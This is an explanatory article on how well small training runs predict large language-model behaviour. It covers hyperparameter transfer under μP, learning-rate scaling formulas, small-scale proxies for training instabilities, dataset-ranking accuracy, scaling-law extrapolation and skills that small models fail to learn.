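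Some common methods make this problem worse. Yin and Steinhardt call the highest-scoring 2% of a model's heads its induction heads. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads, that cutoff would select about 20 heads even if no head did much induction. The scores themselves are more informative. Induction scores were similar across model sizes, but function-vector scores were very low in both the 70-million-parameter model and Llama 2 7B.

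The helix also reflects what Kantamneni and Tegmark expected, since they included a period of 100 partly because people count in tens. To guard against fitting a pattern that wasn't there, they shuffled the numbers and refitted the helix, and this version had no causal effect on the model's answers. Removing the real helix hurt addition about as much as removing the whole representation of the number. Selective searching cannot easily explain that result, or the finding that removing induction heads did far more harm than removing random heads.

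These controls show that a model uses the structure for the task tested, but the structure may be only part of the explanation. On multiplication by 1.5, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix recovered less of the right answer than the principal components did, scoring 5.16 against 6.65. The helix also did worse on integer division and solving a simple equation for x. The models evidently represent something about numbers that the helix does not capture.

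This objection applies most strongly to evidence from sparse autoencoders, because the method always produces a dictionary and researchers usually present the entries they can interpret. Comparisons with random networks help, as do measurements of how much of the model's behaviour the dictionary leaves out.

Researchers could reduce the bias by starting from the large model, finding the components that matter most for a task, and counting how many match a circuit known from toy models. Research on function vectors came close to this, because two groups discovered them in pretrained language models with billions of parameters. Yin and Steinhardt compared the attention heads that produce function vectors with induction heads, which were already known from toy models. In the larger models, the function vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning.

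## How can a small model be set up so that its settings carry over?

Induction heads appear in language models of very different sizes without special setup, but the best learning rate usually changes with size. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *Tensor Programs V* that the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 in networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. They then rescaled the training using the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which kept the best rate nearly the same at every width. Vyas and colleagues used μP to keep features changing during training in wide networks. With μP, a developer can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one.

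### Why the learning rate falls as 1/n

μP aims to make each layer's output change by a similar amount per step at every width. Take one neuron in a hidden layer with n inputs, each about 1 in size:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ⋯ + wₙxₙ

The initial weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Setting the initial size of the weights to about 1/√n therefore keeps the size of y near 1.

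The changes made by training add up instead of cancelling. The gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so a step on one example shifts all n terms in the same direction. Adam changes each weight by about η, the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The n changes therefore add up to about n·η, and η must fall as 1/n to keep that total constant. Going from a width of 256 to 4,096 multiplies n by 16, so a rate of 0.01 becomes 0.000625. If the rate stayed at 0.01, one step could change y by up to 40.96 in the wide network, compared with 2.56 in the narrow one.

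The embedding and output layers need different rules. In the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, a token uses only its own weights, so the number of terms in each sum doesn't grow with width. The output layer adds up aligned changes in n features, so its weights have to start at about 1/n instead of 1/√n.

| Weights | Adam learning rate at width 256 | Adam learning rate at width 4,096 | Starting variance at width 4,096 |
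|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.01 | 0.01 | the same |
| Hidden | 0.01 | 0.000625 | 16 times smaller |
| Output | 0.01 | 0.000625 | 256 times smaller |

If the whole network shared one learning rate, lowering it would leave the embeddings of a wide model almost untrained. Very wide networks trained with plain gradient descent would end up in the lazy regime.

### From 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters

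Yang and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They shrank the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and trained this small model 467 times with random settings on 4 or 16 billion tokens. The search used about 7% as much compute as training the large model on 300 billion tokens. With the chosen settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. The tuned model performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

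The two runs also differed in how they encoded token positions, in numerical precision and in the learning-rate schedule, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with μP. The test still shows that a large model can train well with settings from a model 168 times smaller.

A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation gives a cleaner comparison. With the same compute, Yang and colleagues could try five settings on a 40-million-parameter model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.00 when they tuned the full model directly and 35.33 when they used μP to copy settings from the narrow one. Copying those settings without μP made training diverge. The gain came from trying more settings, since direct tuning was slightly better when both methods had the same number of tries.

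Tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one saves compute only if the best settings stop changing at a width where the loss is still improving. Otherwise the small model would either give the wrong settings or perform as well as the large one. Yang and colleagues observed that the best settings stop changing before the loss stops improving, but could not explain why. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou gave the first formal proof of transfer across width in 2026, and it covers only linear networks.

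### Depth, experts and other dimensions

The 2022 theory covered width. Yang and colleagues also found that many settings carried over when they changed the depth, batch size or training time of small transformers, but the best scale for the starting weights did not carry over well across depth. Dey and colleagues later supplied a rule for depth, their 1/L scaling, which they named CompleteP. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the same rule from a condition on the size of the weight matrices, without the argument about lazy layers. They also extended μP to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their weights.

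Mixture-of-experts models add two more dimensions, the number of experts and their size. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extends CompleteP to both. The best learning rate and starting scale found on models with 38 million active parameters carried over to models with about 2 billion total parameters. All of these runs used a billion tokens and the same share of active experts per token. That share matters because an expert learns only from the tokens sent to it. If each token uses one expert in eight instead of one in four, each expert gets half as much data per step, and the best settings may change.

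A transferred learning rate is often slightly worse than the best one. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), the best rate at a width of 128 remained nearly optimal up to a width of 1,024, with a loss difference of at most 0.8%. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, the estimate used earlier for optimizer speed-ups, a 0.8% difference is equivalent to about 17% in compute. That difference is small enough to accept in order to skip a search at full size, but large enough to distort a comparison between two methods.

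### Longer training

The derivation assumes that the width is far larger than the number of training steps. But in practice, a language model may be a few thousand neurons wide and train for hundreds of thousands of steps. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out this mismatch and attributes part of μP's success despite it to the embedding layer's learning rate, which is much higher under μP than in the usual setup. Setting that rate too low holds back the rest of the network and can make training unstable.

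Developers also train larger models on more data, and μP has no rule for that. In the GPT-3 test, the best settings looked much the same for 4 and 16 billion tokens, but that is only a fourfold difference. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings do not carry over unchanged to a different number of training tokens, and added separate adjustments for batch size and training length. *Summer-22B* (2026), a report on a video model by its own developers, describes moving from 30 million to a billion parameters and from 1,000 to 100,000 steps "with minimal adjustment".

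### How much of the work does weight decay do?

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, argue that the reasoning behind μP holds only briefly at the start of training. They separate the change in a layer's output into two factors:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio compares how strongly an update acts on the layer's inputs with how strongly the existing weights do. μP assumes that this ratio grows with width n as √n, so the relative change in weights has to shrink as 1/√n. In Llama-style language models, the ratio depended on width at first but soon fell to about 1 at every width.

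The batch size helps explain the fall in alignment. The argument for aligned changes is based on one example at a time, but each update in these models combined about a million tokens, while a layer had at most 6,144 inputs. For any one token, the combined effect of all the others can outweigh the aligned part of the update. Alignment stays high early in training because the gradients of different tokens are similar, and it falls as they become less alike.

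Once the ratio is about 1 everywhere, the relative change in weights should be the same at every width. Weight decay can achieve this. It shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient, and this shrinkage eventually balances the growth from gradient updates. The relative change per step is then proportional to √(ηλ). μP lowers η for wider models. Standard scaling leaves λ unchanged, so the relative change falls with width, while independent scaling raises λ to keep ηλ constant. The table shows both for the earlier example, with λ = 0.1 at width 256.

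| Model | η | λ | ηλ | Relative change late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Width 4,096, standard | 0.000625 | 0.1 | 0.0000625 | 0.25 |
| Width 4,096, independent | 0.000625 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 1 |

Standard scaling follows the theory behind μP throughout training, while independent scaling eventually departs from it. Yet in runs of 20 billion tokens with models of up to a billion parameters, the learning rate transferred well only with independent scaling. Kosson and colleagues cite four earlier papers that found the same.

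On this account, μP's lower learning rate mainly acts as an extra warm-up. In the example, the wide model's first relative updates are one-sixteenth the size they would be with the narrow model's settings, and the difference fades as weight decay takes over. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping μP's scaling and adding a warm-up in which the learning rate rose exponentially. The best learning rate still transferred well, although the new warm-up sometimes needed tuning and was slightly less stable at high rates. A longer linear warm-up did not work as well.

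Supporters of μP differ on the role of weight decay. Yang and colleagues grouped it with dropout as regularization, which they did not expect to transfer because the right amount depends on dataset size. Wang and Aitchison proposed in 2025 that a model trained with AdamW is roughly an average of its recent updates, that weight decay sets how far back the average reaches, and that this span should stay the same across sizes. Kosson and colleagues object that later updates depend on earlier ones, so a model is more than an average of them. Chickering and colleagues derive a scaling rule for weight decay from the same condition as the rest of μP.

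The measurements are strong evidence against the original explanation for most of training, but μP with independent weight decay remains a sound recipe. It may need adjusting for longer runs, since Xiao found that a constant decay per step fell behind in large models that trained for more steps. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) proposes transferring the effective learning rate, which combines the learning rate and weight decay, because μP alone does not account for larger datasets.

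### Fitting a formula for the learning rate

Developers can also leave the model as it is, measure the best learning rate at several sizes and fit a formula. Step Law, published by Houyi Li and colleagues in 2025, is a detailed example:

η* = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

B* = 0.58 · D^0.571

Here η* is the best peak learning rate, B* the best batch size in tokens, N the number of parameters outside the embedding layer, and D the number of training tokens. The best learning rate falls about fivefold when the model is ten times larger and roughly doubles with ten times the data. Li and colleagues fitted the formulas to models of 59 million to a billion parameters, trained on 2 to 100 billion tokens. Within that range, the recommended settings gave a loss within 0.094% of the best found by an exhaustive search.

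In September 2026 Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested the formulas below that range. Their main fit used 815 training runs on models of 0.25 to 2.03 million parameters. Step Law's learning rate was too high in every case, typically by a factor of four. A formula of the same shape still fitted reasonably well with new constants:

η* = 0.0985 · N^(−0.508) · D^0.238

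B* = 0.00036 · D^0.931

The best batch size again depended on the amount of data and not on the size of the model.

The models' small size is only one possible cause of the difference. They were trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Step Law. Warm-up took 5% of each run instead of a fixed 2,000 steps, and all runs used one random seed. The study also leaves sizes between 5 and 59 million parameters untested.

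A researcher starting from tiny models would want to use the new formulas in the other direction. Applying both sets of formulas to a small model and a much larger one shows how far that might work.

| Model and data | Rate, Step Law | Rate, new fit | Batch, Step Law | Batch, new fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, 134 million tokens | 0.030 | 0.0076 | 25,000 | 13,000 |
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 1.1 million | 6.3 million |

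At a billion parameters, the formula from tiny models gives a learning rate only about a third below Step Law's, but a batch size almost six times as large. The batch size is too large because its exponent in the formula is much steeper than Step Law's, and the error compounds as the data grows several hundredfold.

### Making a small model fail like a large one

μP lowers the learning rate to stop a wide model from becoming unstable. A researcher can reverse the reasoning and raise the rate in a small model until it shows the instabilities of a large one. Yang and colleagues did this when a transformer with a width of 8,192 diverged partway through training. They transferred its settings back to a width of 256, where training diverged too, and traced the failure to attention scores that had grown too large. The same cause turned out to apply to the wide model.

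Wortsman, Liu and colleagues studied this approach systematically in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), starting with two known problems. In the first, attention scores grow until each position attends to just one other, which had disrupted the training of a 22-billion-parameter image model. The same growth occurred in small language models at high learning rates. QK-Norm, the fix used in the large model, also worked in the small ones and allowed a 1.2-billion-parameter model to train at a learning rate of 0.3.

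The second problem concerns the output scores, which can all drift to very negative values. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the drift. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in a model with 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. The remedy is a small penalty called z-loss,

0.0001 · (log Z)²

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores. The penalty keeps log Z near zero and prevented the divergence in small models, as it had in large ones.

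Both cases started from failures that researchers already knew from large models. Wortsman and colleagues also used smaller models to predict a failure in a larger one. They measured the largest attention score at several model sizes and fitted a curve for each learning rate. Every run with a score above 10,000 had diverged, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 would cross that value at the next size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without QK-Norm, and it diverged, with a largest score close to the predicted one.

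Tracking other measurements across model sizes revealed a less familiar problem. Adam divides each update by the typical size of the gradient plus a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. As models and learning rates grew, gradients shrank to about the size of that constant, which made the updates too small. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3.

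Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not the sudden loss spikes that also interrupt large runs. A high learning rate can cause failures in a small model that a large one would never have at its usual settings, so a fix that works in the small model still needs testing at the larger size.

They also tested μP. It kept the best learning rate stable across model sizes, but it neither lowered the loss nor made QK-Norm unnecessary at high learning rates. They used independent weight decay by default, so the stable learning rate fits both the account of Kosson and colleagues and the original theory.

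To reuse a small model's learning rate in a large model, or to reproduce a large model's instability in a small one, researchers have to set up the models so that their training dynamics match. Some structures, such as induction heads, persist at larger scale without this adjustment. The match holds only for changes that someone has worked out a rule for, so a new kind of layer or a much longer run can break it.

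## How often do small training runs predict large ones correctly?

The dataset or architecture that works better in a small model may work worse in a large one, even when a developer matches the two models' settings. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to make many predictions from small runs and check all of them against large runs. They have done this most thoroughly for training data, where small runs correctly predict which of two datasets is better for the large model about 80% of the time. There is much less evidence for architectures and individual skills.

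### Choosing between datasets

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on 25 text datasets that differed in their sources, quality filters and degree of deduplication. For each dataset, it trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio.

For each of the 300 pairs formed by the 25 datasets, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judging by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Small runs with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so compute grows as the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter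 run needs about 2% of the compute of the large one. The share of correct predictions rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the compute used for the small runs.

DataDecide also tested eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small models for each dataset and extrapolating it. None gave better decisions than ranking the datasets at one small size with the same compute. Extrapolation can in principle predict a crossover, which a ranking at one size cannot. But a small error in either curve can move the predicted crossing a long way, as it did in Xiao's comparison of two training recipes. The measured trends in DataDecide crossed often, though it was hard to tell true crossovers from noise.

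The success rate also depended on the benchmark. Small runs predicted the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, required far more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the predictions were hardly better than guessing unless they came from partly trained models of the target size.

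Scoring small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, often improved predictions, since all-or-nothing scores can hide gradual progress. On two programming benchmarks, this raised the share of correct choices from about chance to 80%. With probability scores, several benchmarks became more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute, equivalent to training a model of about 10 million parameters. The change did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

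### Small gaps and noisy benchmarks

The 80% figure averages over easy and hard comparisons. Suppose one dataset is truly better by the same number of percentage points at both sizes, and chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1 point. The small runs then pick the better dataset with the following probabilities.

| True gap | One run per dataset | Average of three runs per dataset |
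|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64% | 73% |
| 1 point | 76% | 89% |
| 2 points | 92% | 99% |

A standard deviation of 1 point is realistic. At a billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 2 points for some datasets on most benchmarks. Comparisons between two versions of the same filter should therefore be right less often than comparisons between two very different datasets, though mistakes on close pairs also matter less.

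Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this idea into a test of benchmarks:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores / their average

Signal is how much benchmark scores differ between models trained on different data, and noise is how much they vary between checkpoints near the end of a single training run. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models picked the right dataset, while neither measure alone was a good guide. Measuring noise this way needs no extra training. To check that it was a fair substitute for repeated runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, half with different starting weights and half with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between those runs also varied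 more between checkpoints.

The analysis used the DataDecide models, so it does not independently confirm the 80% figure, but it helps researchers decide which benchmarks to trust. Averaging scores over several checkpoints made predictions more reliable, and so did dropping noisy parts of a benchmark, even when fewer than half the questions remained.

### A learning rate can reverse the ranking

Researchers who compare datasets usually train every small model with the same hyperparameters to make the comparison fair, but the team that trains the large model will tune its hyperparameters to the chosen dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that small runs should therefore identify the dataset that is best after tuning, which fixed hyperparameters can miss. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM, a filtered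 web dataset, and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original gave better results at one common learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the ranking.

A single training step shows how this can happen. The change in validation loss is approximately

−ηa + ½η²c

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and c measures how strongly the validation loss curves along the training gradient. Let dataset A have a = 1 and c = 20, and dataset B have a = 0.9 and c = 10. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0090 and B by 0.0085. At η = 0.03, A lowers it by 0.0210 and B by 0.0225. The ranking reverses at η = 0.02.

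Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a tiny learning rate, where the curvature term hardly matters. They ranked 23 datasets using the 125-million-parameter model and compared that ranking with one from a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. At a common learning rate of 0.0003, the two rankings disagreed badly. At a tiny learning rate (the paper gives 10⁻⁵ in one place and 10⁻⁶ in another), the rank correlation was above 0.95. For roughly bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.95 means that about 90% of dataset pairs are in the right order.

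The one-step argument explains the ranking reversals better than it explains why a tiny learning rate prevents them. In the example, each dataset's best learning rate is a/c, which lowers the loss by a²/(2c), or 0.025 for A and 0.041 for B. Dataset B is therefore better after tuning, even though a tiny learning rate favours A. Wang and colleagues prove that the tiny-rate ranking becomes correct in very wide random-feature models, whose hidden features stay fixed during training. For ordinary networks, whose features change, the evidence is the measured correlation.

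Wang and colleagues' result is not directly comparable with the 80% from DataDecide, because they predicted the loss on one collection of text, which is usually less noisy than benchmark accuracy. DataDecide also did not tune the large models to each dataset, so we can't tell from its figure whether a winning dataset would still win after tuning.

### Predicting a score

Choosing a dataset requires only the order of the results. Forecasting how well a large model will do on a task is harder, because the score has to follow a regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked for such curves in results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for 46 tasks. They tested the form

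y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the task score and x is the loss on held-out text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted it closely. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

Lourie, Hu and Cho classified the shapes of finished curves and did not score any forecasts, so their result does not show that small runs predict 39% of tasks correctly. Another formula might predict some of the irregular tasks, and a task that fits the formula in small models might stop fitting it in larger ones.

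The curves also changed with details of the experiment. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the training dataset RedPajama looked better than C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4's validation text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. This is a reason to be cautious about rankings based on one validation set, including the one in the tiny-learning-rate experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA improved smoothly in the DataDecide models but rose and fell in those of Gadre and colleagues, who used a version with fewer answer choices.

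Heineman and colleagues tested forecasts by fitting scaling laws to smaller models and predicting the results of OLMo 2 13B on 30 tasks. The errors tended to be larger on tasks where the 13-billion-parameter model's score fluctuated more near the end of training, with a correlation of 0.65. On four tasks, including MMLU and SocialIQA, the error was around 2–3%. An error that small is convincing only if the score is steady, because otherwise it may be luck.

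### Tuning hundreds of tiny models

When researchers compare architectures using the same data, models with the same pretraining loss tend to have similar abilities, so researchers can compare losses without forecasting benchmark scores. But the lowest loss a small model can reach is hard to find. In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and fitted a scaling law to the best result at each size. Whether they could see a law depended on how many configurations they tried.

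At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The last two columns below show the chance, calculated from these shares, that a random search includes at least one such configuration.

| Configurations per size | Scaling law | Chance at 4 million parameters | Chance at 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
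| 4 | not visible | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate | 73% | 99% |
| 64 | visible but imprecise | 99% | over 99% |
| 256 | accurate | over 99% | over 99% |

With only a few configurations, the measured loss of the smallest models is often far too high, which distorts the trend. Searching 64 configurations almost always gets within 0.1 bits, but at about four characters per token that is nearly 0.3 nats per token, many times the differences in loss between good optimizers. The percentages also depend on the search range. The researchers tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and a narrower range around sensible values would need fewer tries.

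Larger models are easier to tune partly because fewer combinations of settings matter. Lourie and colleagues estimate an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, that falls towards 1 as models grow. Without random noise, the gap between the best loss found and the best possible shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of runs. A search that takes 100 runs when γ is 2 takes about 14 when γ is 1, and nearly 860 when γ is 3.

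Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all produced a reasonable scaling law, even though Porian and colleagues had shown that the count can change the recommended model size. Decaying the learning rate at the end of training made the law much more precise, but the trend was recognizable without it.

### Pre-norm or post-norm?

Lourie and colleagues then used only small models to try to answer an old question about where a transformer should normalize its internal numbers, which means rescaling them to a standard size. The original design normalized them after adding each layer's output to the running total (post-norm). Most later models normalize the input to each layer instead (pre-norm), which makes training more stable. Researchers needed almost three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on pre-norm.

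Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm and post-norm in models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried about 510 configurations of it at the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The whole search used about as much compute as four or five training runs at a billion parameters. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. Pre-norm had the better scaling law over the sizes tested, and many post-norm runs ended at a poor loss even in the larger models.

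The forecast beyond those sizes depended on whether the scaling law gave each architecture its own irreducible loss or one shared value. With separate values, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better, while with a shared value pre-norm stayed ahead. Both versions predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so the data did not show which was right.

Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better in the range where the fits were reliable. Developers also use pre-norm, but the researchers knew that was the accepted answer before they began. A similar test on an open question would be stronger evidence, particularly if the researchers committed to one assumption about the irreducible loss beforehand.

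### Why extrapolation magnifies errors

Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of training runs, each with 128 runs at each of four model sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. The fits' estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely because the losses of such small models are still too far above that limit to determine it precisely.

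Extrapolation can magnify measurement errors even if the irreducible loss is known. The remaining loss then follows a straight line on a log-log plot. If the line is fitted to four model sizes, each double the one before, and used to predict the next size up, a 1% error in the largest model's remaining loss moves the prediction by 1%, while the same error for the second-smallest model has no effect. If the target is k doublings beyond the largest model, the error in that model's remaining loss is multiplied by 0.7 + 0.3k. Going from 34 million to 70 billion parameters takes about 11 doublings, so a 1% error becomes about 4%.

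Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend using small models to understand how an architecture behaves, and caution against picking the architecture with the lowest extrapolated loss. Their advice applies only to changes in the model. When the data changes, loss no longer tracks ability, so data researchers have to rely on benchmarks.

### Synthetic tests of architectures

Comparing architectures on synthetic tasks is faster than training language models. In 2024 Poli and colleagues tested architectures on simple token manipulation, such as recalling, copying and compressing sequences. They also trained more than 500 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Architectures that did better on the synthetic tests tended to reach a lower language-modelling loss for the same compute. This correlation supports using such tests to screen designs, but it doesn't show how often the higher-scoring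 of two similar designs would also perform better at scale.

In 2025, Allen-Zhu used synthetic tasks to study Canon layers, which mix each token's internal representation with those of the few tokens before it. He argued that pretraining runs of about a billion parameters are often too noisy to separate architectures, while controlled tasks show clear differences in skills such as multi-step reasoning. He later reported that Canon layers also helped language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. This is one successful design, checked by the researcher who proposed it, so it can't establish a general success rate. Synthetic tests can also mislead when models are poorly tuned, which had made some recurrent models look incapable of associative recall.

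### Skills that small models do not learn

A small model may also fail to show something that a large one would. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this in a toy model that learns a mixture of regression tasks. Each task has several features, and the value of learning a feature is

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

A model of width N ends up with the N features that have the highest utility. Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by its task's share of the data, so the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so a model of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task. More data of the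 same kind cannot help, because the ranking stays the same. Raising the rare task's share to 12% would move its best feature into third place.

In the toy experiments, training ten times longer brought no further improvement. Narrow models briefly learned a rare task after seeing examples of it, but updates from common tasks then overwrote what they had learned. Wider models kept enough of it to build on when they next saw examples. Complex tasks were also harder for narrow models, because the value of these tasks is spread over more features.

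Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added two artificial tasks to the pretraining text: modular addition and comparing two symbols in a hidden order. The frequency of each task ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. When examples were rare, only the larger models learned the tasks well enough to answer held-out questions. Models also learned a task less well when there were longer gaps between its appearances, even if its overall frequency stayed the same. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often interfered with the comparison task, while in the 1-billion-parameter model they were almost perpendicular to the task's own updates.

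Some of the larger models also grokked modular addition when it appeared often in the training data. This fits the earlier explanation that grokking needs repetition. Each task had only 5,000 training examples, so with a thousand of them in each batch, a run of 50,000 steps would repeat each example about 10,000 times, even though the surrounding text was mostly new.

The evidence from language models is narrower than the theory. Huang and colleagues varied complexity and tested much longer training only in the toy setup, so the small OLMo models might have learned some rare tasks with more training. Still, the results show that a skill's absence from a small model is weak evidence that a large one will lack it. A researcher can make the test more informative by adding examples of the skill to the small model's training data.

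### Which rates can serve as a starting estimate?

| Question | Sizes compared | Result | Use as a starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two datasets gives better benchmark scores? | 150 million to 1 billion | about 80% of pairs correct | yes, for similar comparisons |
| Which dataset gives a lower loss after tuning? | 125 million to 1 billion | rank correlation above 0.95 | only with a tiny learning rate and the same kind of validation loss |
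| Will a task score follow a simple curve? | existing models of several sizes | 39% of tasks did | no, since that study scored no forecasts |
| Which architecture is better? | 4 to 134 million, then extrapolation | agreed with the accepted answer in one case | no |
| Will a large model lack a skill that a small one lacks? | 4 million to 4 billion | often not, if the skill is rare | no |

The 80% figure is the most useful because it comes from hundreds of comparisons with known outcomes. It covers a sevenfold increase in model size, and predictions in DataDecide got worse as the small runs used a smaller share of the target compute, so a jump from 150 million parameters to several hundred billion would probably have a lower success rate. Nobody has published a comparable test at that scale. The figure also measures how often small runs pick the better of two datasets. The chance that they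 pick the best of 25 is different, because that dataset has to beat all 24 others.

Applying the same 80% to a new optimizer or a newly discovered mechanism would be a mistake. Optimizer comparisons depend heavily on tuning, and some speed-ups shrink as models grow. Researchers have reported several successful searches for mechanisms such as induction heads in large models, but they have not counted the failed searches.

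## How should a researcher weigh a new toy finding?

A researcher who reads about a new optimizer, circuit or training phenomenon has no measured rate of how often such findings transfer, and usually lacks the compute to test the finding in a large model. Checks that take fewer resources can still show whether it is likely to transfer. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive, so that a weak finding fails early.

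### Checks on paper

It helps to first write down what is being claimed: that a phenomenon occurs, that a mechanism explains it, that a method beats the standard one, or that a quantity takes a certain value. Each claim needs its own level of confidence, and a combination of claims is less likely to hold than any one of them. If a researcher gives a phenomenon a 50% chance of occurring in large models, and the proposed mechanism a 40% chance of being the cause if it does, the chance that both transfer is 20%.

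The researcher can then list the conditions the mechanism needs and compare them with the large-scale recipe: minibatches, an adaptive optimizer, mild weight decay and about one pass over the data. Many differences will turn out not to matter, but some will rule the mechanism out. Grokking, for example, needs many passes over the same examples, which single-pass pretraining doesn't provide. Induction heads need little more than repeated text and two layers, conditions that every large language model meets.

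Confidence should fall close to zero if the recipe lacks a necessary condition, however careful the toy experiment was. It should rise only a little if every known condition is present, because the mechanism may also depend on conditions nobody thought to list.

### Checks in the toy model

The list of necessary conditions comes from the proposed explanation, which may be wrong. To test the list, the researcher can move the toy model towards the large-scale recipe one setting at a time, for example by replacing full batches with minibatches or tanh with an activation that does not saturate. A final run should combine all the changes, because two changes that are harmless separately can destroy the effect together.

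An effect that survives all these tests deserves moderately more confidence. If it disappears when one condition changes, the finding may still be true wherever that condition holds, and comparing the condition with the training recipe for large models shows whether it holds there. Sometimes an effect persists after a condition its explanation requires is removed. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found that tanh networks still compressed without minibatch noise, which was evidence against noise as the cause but not against compression.

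A researcher with saved outputs can try a different estimator or scoring rule even earlier. If the effect vanishes under a measure with different assumptions, the researcher should be much less confident in the original claim. If it persists, it is less likely to be an artifact of the measure, but the researcher has still learned nothing about the role of the training regime.

For a new method, the next step is to retune the baseline. If the method keeps its advantage when both are tuned equally, it is worth testing in larger models. If most of the advantage disappears, the researcher should be much less confident than at the start that the result will transfer, because little of the advantage is left.

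### Larger sizes and public checkpoints

According to Magnusson and colleagues, developers usually test pretraining data at one small model size or fit a trend over several. Testing at a single size cannot show whether a new effect grows or fades with scale. Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many similar ones. With three sizes, a researcher can fit the trend to two and check it on the third. When data grows in proportion to model size, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

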